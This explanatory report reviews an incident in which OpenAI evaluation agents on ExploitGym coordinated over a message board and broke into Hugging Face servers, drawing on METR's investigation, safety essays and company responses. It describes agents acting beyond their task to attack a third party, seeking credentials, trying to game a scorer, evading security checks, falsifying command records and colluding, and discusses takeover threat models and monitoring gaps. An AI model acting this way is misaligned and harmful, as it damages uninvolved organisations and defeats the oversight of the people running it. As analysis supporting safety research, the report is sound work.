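OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used in the intended way.

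METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the most detailed outside account of the break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR found that agents stuck on impossible tasks had begun exchanging messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attack escalated on 11 July and ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face shut out the agents that were still running.

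According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Over the next six days, agents took control of part of OpenAI's own research network. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face publicly announced the attack, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

### What the agents were after

According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Stealing answers was not their main aim. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had found a way to work out the answer to any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw.

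The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check which flaw an agent had used, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

OpenAI's account gives more weight to the search for solutions, and METR's figures are consistent with both motives. METR had an AI system classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The system classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR didn't have time to check these classifications carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

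The investigators were two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, spoke to nine of its researchers and obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators couldn't question the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had closed off access to it. The questions agreed for the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or anything that happened after 13 July. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing apart from the redactions it points out. METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction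 decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

Three people had far too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. Its analysis often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was describing, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly deceptive. METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but couldn't rule that out. About 7% of the transcripts were also unreliable in places, because the agents had falsified records of their own commands in what looked like small tests.

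METR's conclusion about motive is therefore only probable. The circumstances support it at least as well as the percentages do, because agents that already had the answers had little reason to steal them.

### What earlier models had foreseen

The agents' willingness to go outside the test to get a better score was the easiest part to foresee. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander calls it a textbook case of something predicted in *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write. *AI 2027* predicted that training AI to complete tasks would give it goals based on success, which it would pursue in ways its developers didn't intend.

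In January 2026, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* noted that Cotra and Carlsmith had both distinguished AI that seeks reward from AI that schemes. (A schemer hides its misalignment during development to serve a long-term aim.)

Carlsmith's argument about power also covers harm to a third party, because access to other people's computers can help an agent pass a test. Of the 100 agents that METR's classifier examined, 66 showed a broader interest in obtaining shared infrastructure or login credentials.

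OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because its task did not authorise it to attack Hugging Face, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Earlier work had partly foreseen this coordination between agents. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warned that other misaligned AIs could easily win over fitness-seeking AIs, because these often take so little to satisfy. MATRA had also warned in May that problems could spread between agents that exchange messages.

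The scale of the cooperation was more surprising. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by Cotra, one of METR's investigators, lists five things that Cotra had been very wrong about beforehand. Cotra had assumed, for example, that only a few agents were involved and that they wanted the answers. Cotra made these guesses after OpenAI had announced the incident, and they were not predictions from Cotra's earlier threat model. But they show that even somebody who had spent years on the subject didn't expect misalignment to look like this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted by Platformer, thought readers of the forum LessWrong would have dismissed the same events in a story as "too on the nose".

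The agents' willingness to make sacrifices for one another fits the earlier models least well. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing to get information for the others, and several ended their own runs this way. An AI that cares only about its own score shouldn't do this. The behaviour has less mysterious explanations, however. Many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents learned to work together.

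### Seeking a score or seeking power

Some security experts saw no misalignment. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, said the model "was doing what it was asked". *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren't just* quotes this remark and replies that ExploitGym's published instructions specify the target and the permitted method. METR's later findings make Stamos's reading hard to defend. The agents had been told to use only the intended flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

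The same essay cautions against blaming OpenAI's alignment methods, because the company had not disclosed which ones it had used on these models. The essay treats the incident as much stronger evidence of poor containment and monitoring than of flaws in those methods.

If the agents did want a better score, the break-in supports one part of the power-seeking models, the claim that an AI doesn't need a grand ambition to acquire access that nobody gave it.

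The incident is weak evidence for long-term scheming and some evidence against it in these models. A patient schemer would have little reason to risk exposure over a test result. The agents often tried to get around automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people. METR adds that its scans could have missed stronger cases.

Carlsmith's later premises, about enormous damage and humanity losing power, are untouched. So is the question of whether a more capable AI would scheme.

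*Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, an essay written before METR's report, argues that score-seeking is less worrying than scheming but could still lead to a takeover, because a sufficiently capable AI might find that the most reliable way to secure a high score is to disempower the people who could lower it. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog calls this threat model coherent but says the incident does not establish it, since score-seeking is only an inferred explanation.

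The essay's case depends partly on OpenAI never having rewarded anything like this attack in training. If it hadn't, the agents' willingness to attempt the attack suggests that AI may also take other drastic steps it has never practised. OpenAI has since reported that complex cheating, such as searching for evaluation code, became more common in a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. The attack was therefore closer to behaviour reinforced in training than it first seemed, although OpenAI doesn't report rewarding any break-ins at other companies.

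Cotra's reading is more alarming. Cotra writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is better understood as a judgement that one more jump of similar size could be enough for agents to try to maintain a hidden presence inside an AI company. It isn't a probability, and there is no agreed scale for measuring the distance. Cotra expects AI to be capable of maintaining such a presence within about six months. A reader replied that most of the ways an AI might then seize power, such as a robot coup, wouldn't be available so soon. Another pointed out that Cotra's six months applied only to the hidden presence.

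80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the incident the first known case in which a company lost control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony for a human. Alexander cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a rogue AI that has escaped its servers and is evading human control. The agents were not rogue in this sense. OpenAI could still stop them once it noticed what they were doing, but it did not notice for days.

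### What organisations changed

Few organisations have publicly revised a threat model or safety framework because of the incident. The clearest case is OpenAI, which called the attack a "warning shot", a term Carlsmith had used for such early failures, and said it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already addressed this kind of danger before the break-in. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomed the framework's coverage of misaligned AI inside the company but noted that only a model's hacking ability would trigger the relevant safeguards. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that hacking ability was not enough to trigger them unless the model could also work independently for long periods. The agents in July reportedly worked independently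 for days, which would seem to meet that condition, as Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) points out.

OpenAI had software that monitored its models' reasoning but wasn't running it on these evaluations. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false.

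It isn't clear how much of this the incident caused. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and announced new safeguards in August. Its representatives said these steps were not a direct response to the incident and were partly due to the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face*). A week later, OpenAI named both the incident and Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards.

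The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Elsewhere, the response was mostly to look for similar cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that Anthropic said three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst ones. That would give modellers better evidence, but it would not itself revise their models.

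California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). According to OpenAI's own account, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access, in late May. The account adds that the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and the evaluations resumed.

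### How often and how bad

One incident is enough to refute the claim that AI agents would never attack an uninvolved company without being told to. After the break-in, OpenAI concluded that isolated computing environments alone can't contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

Estimating a rate from the incident is much harder. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the message board when the attack began quickly joined it. Nearly all of them were copies of one model reading the same messages, so the result is closer to a single observation than to 533 independent trials, which would give a margin of error of only about three percentage points. The rate also depends on which agents are counted, since the 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched.

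When OpenAI tested a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold. Rates from July therefore can't be applied to the products the public uses.

The damage is also a poor guide to how bad such an incident could be. Some agents refused to take part. Another dropped a plan to email a dataset's owner after a fellow agent objected that this would be social engineering. But METR found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and its agreed questions didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why, or how far the attack would have gone if they had continued.
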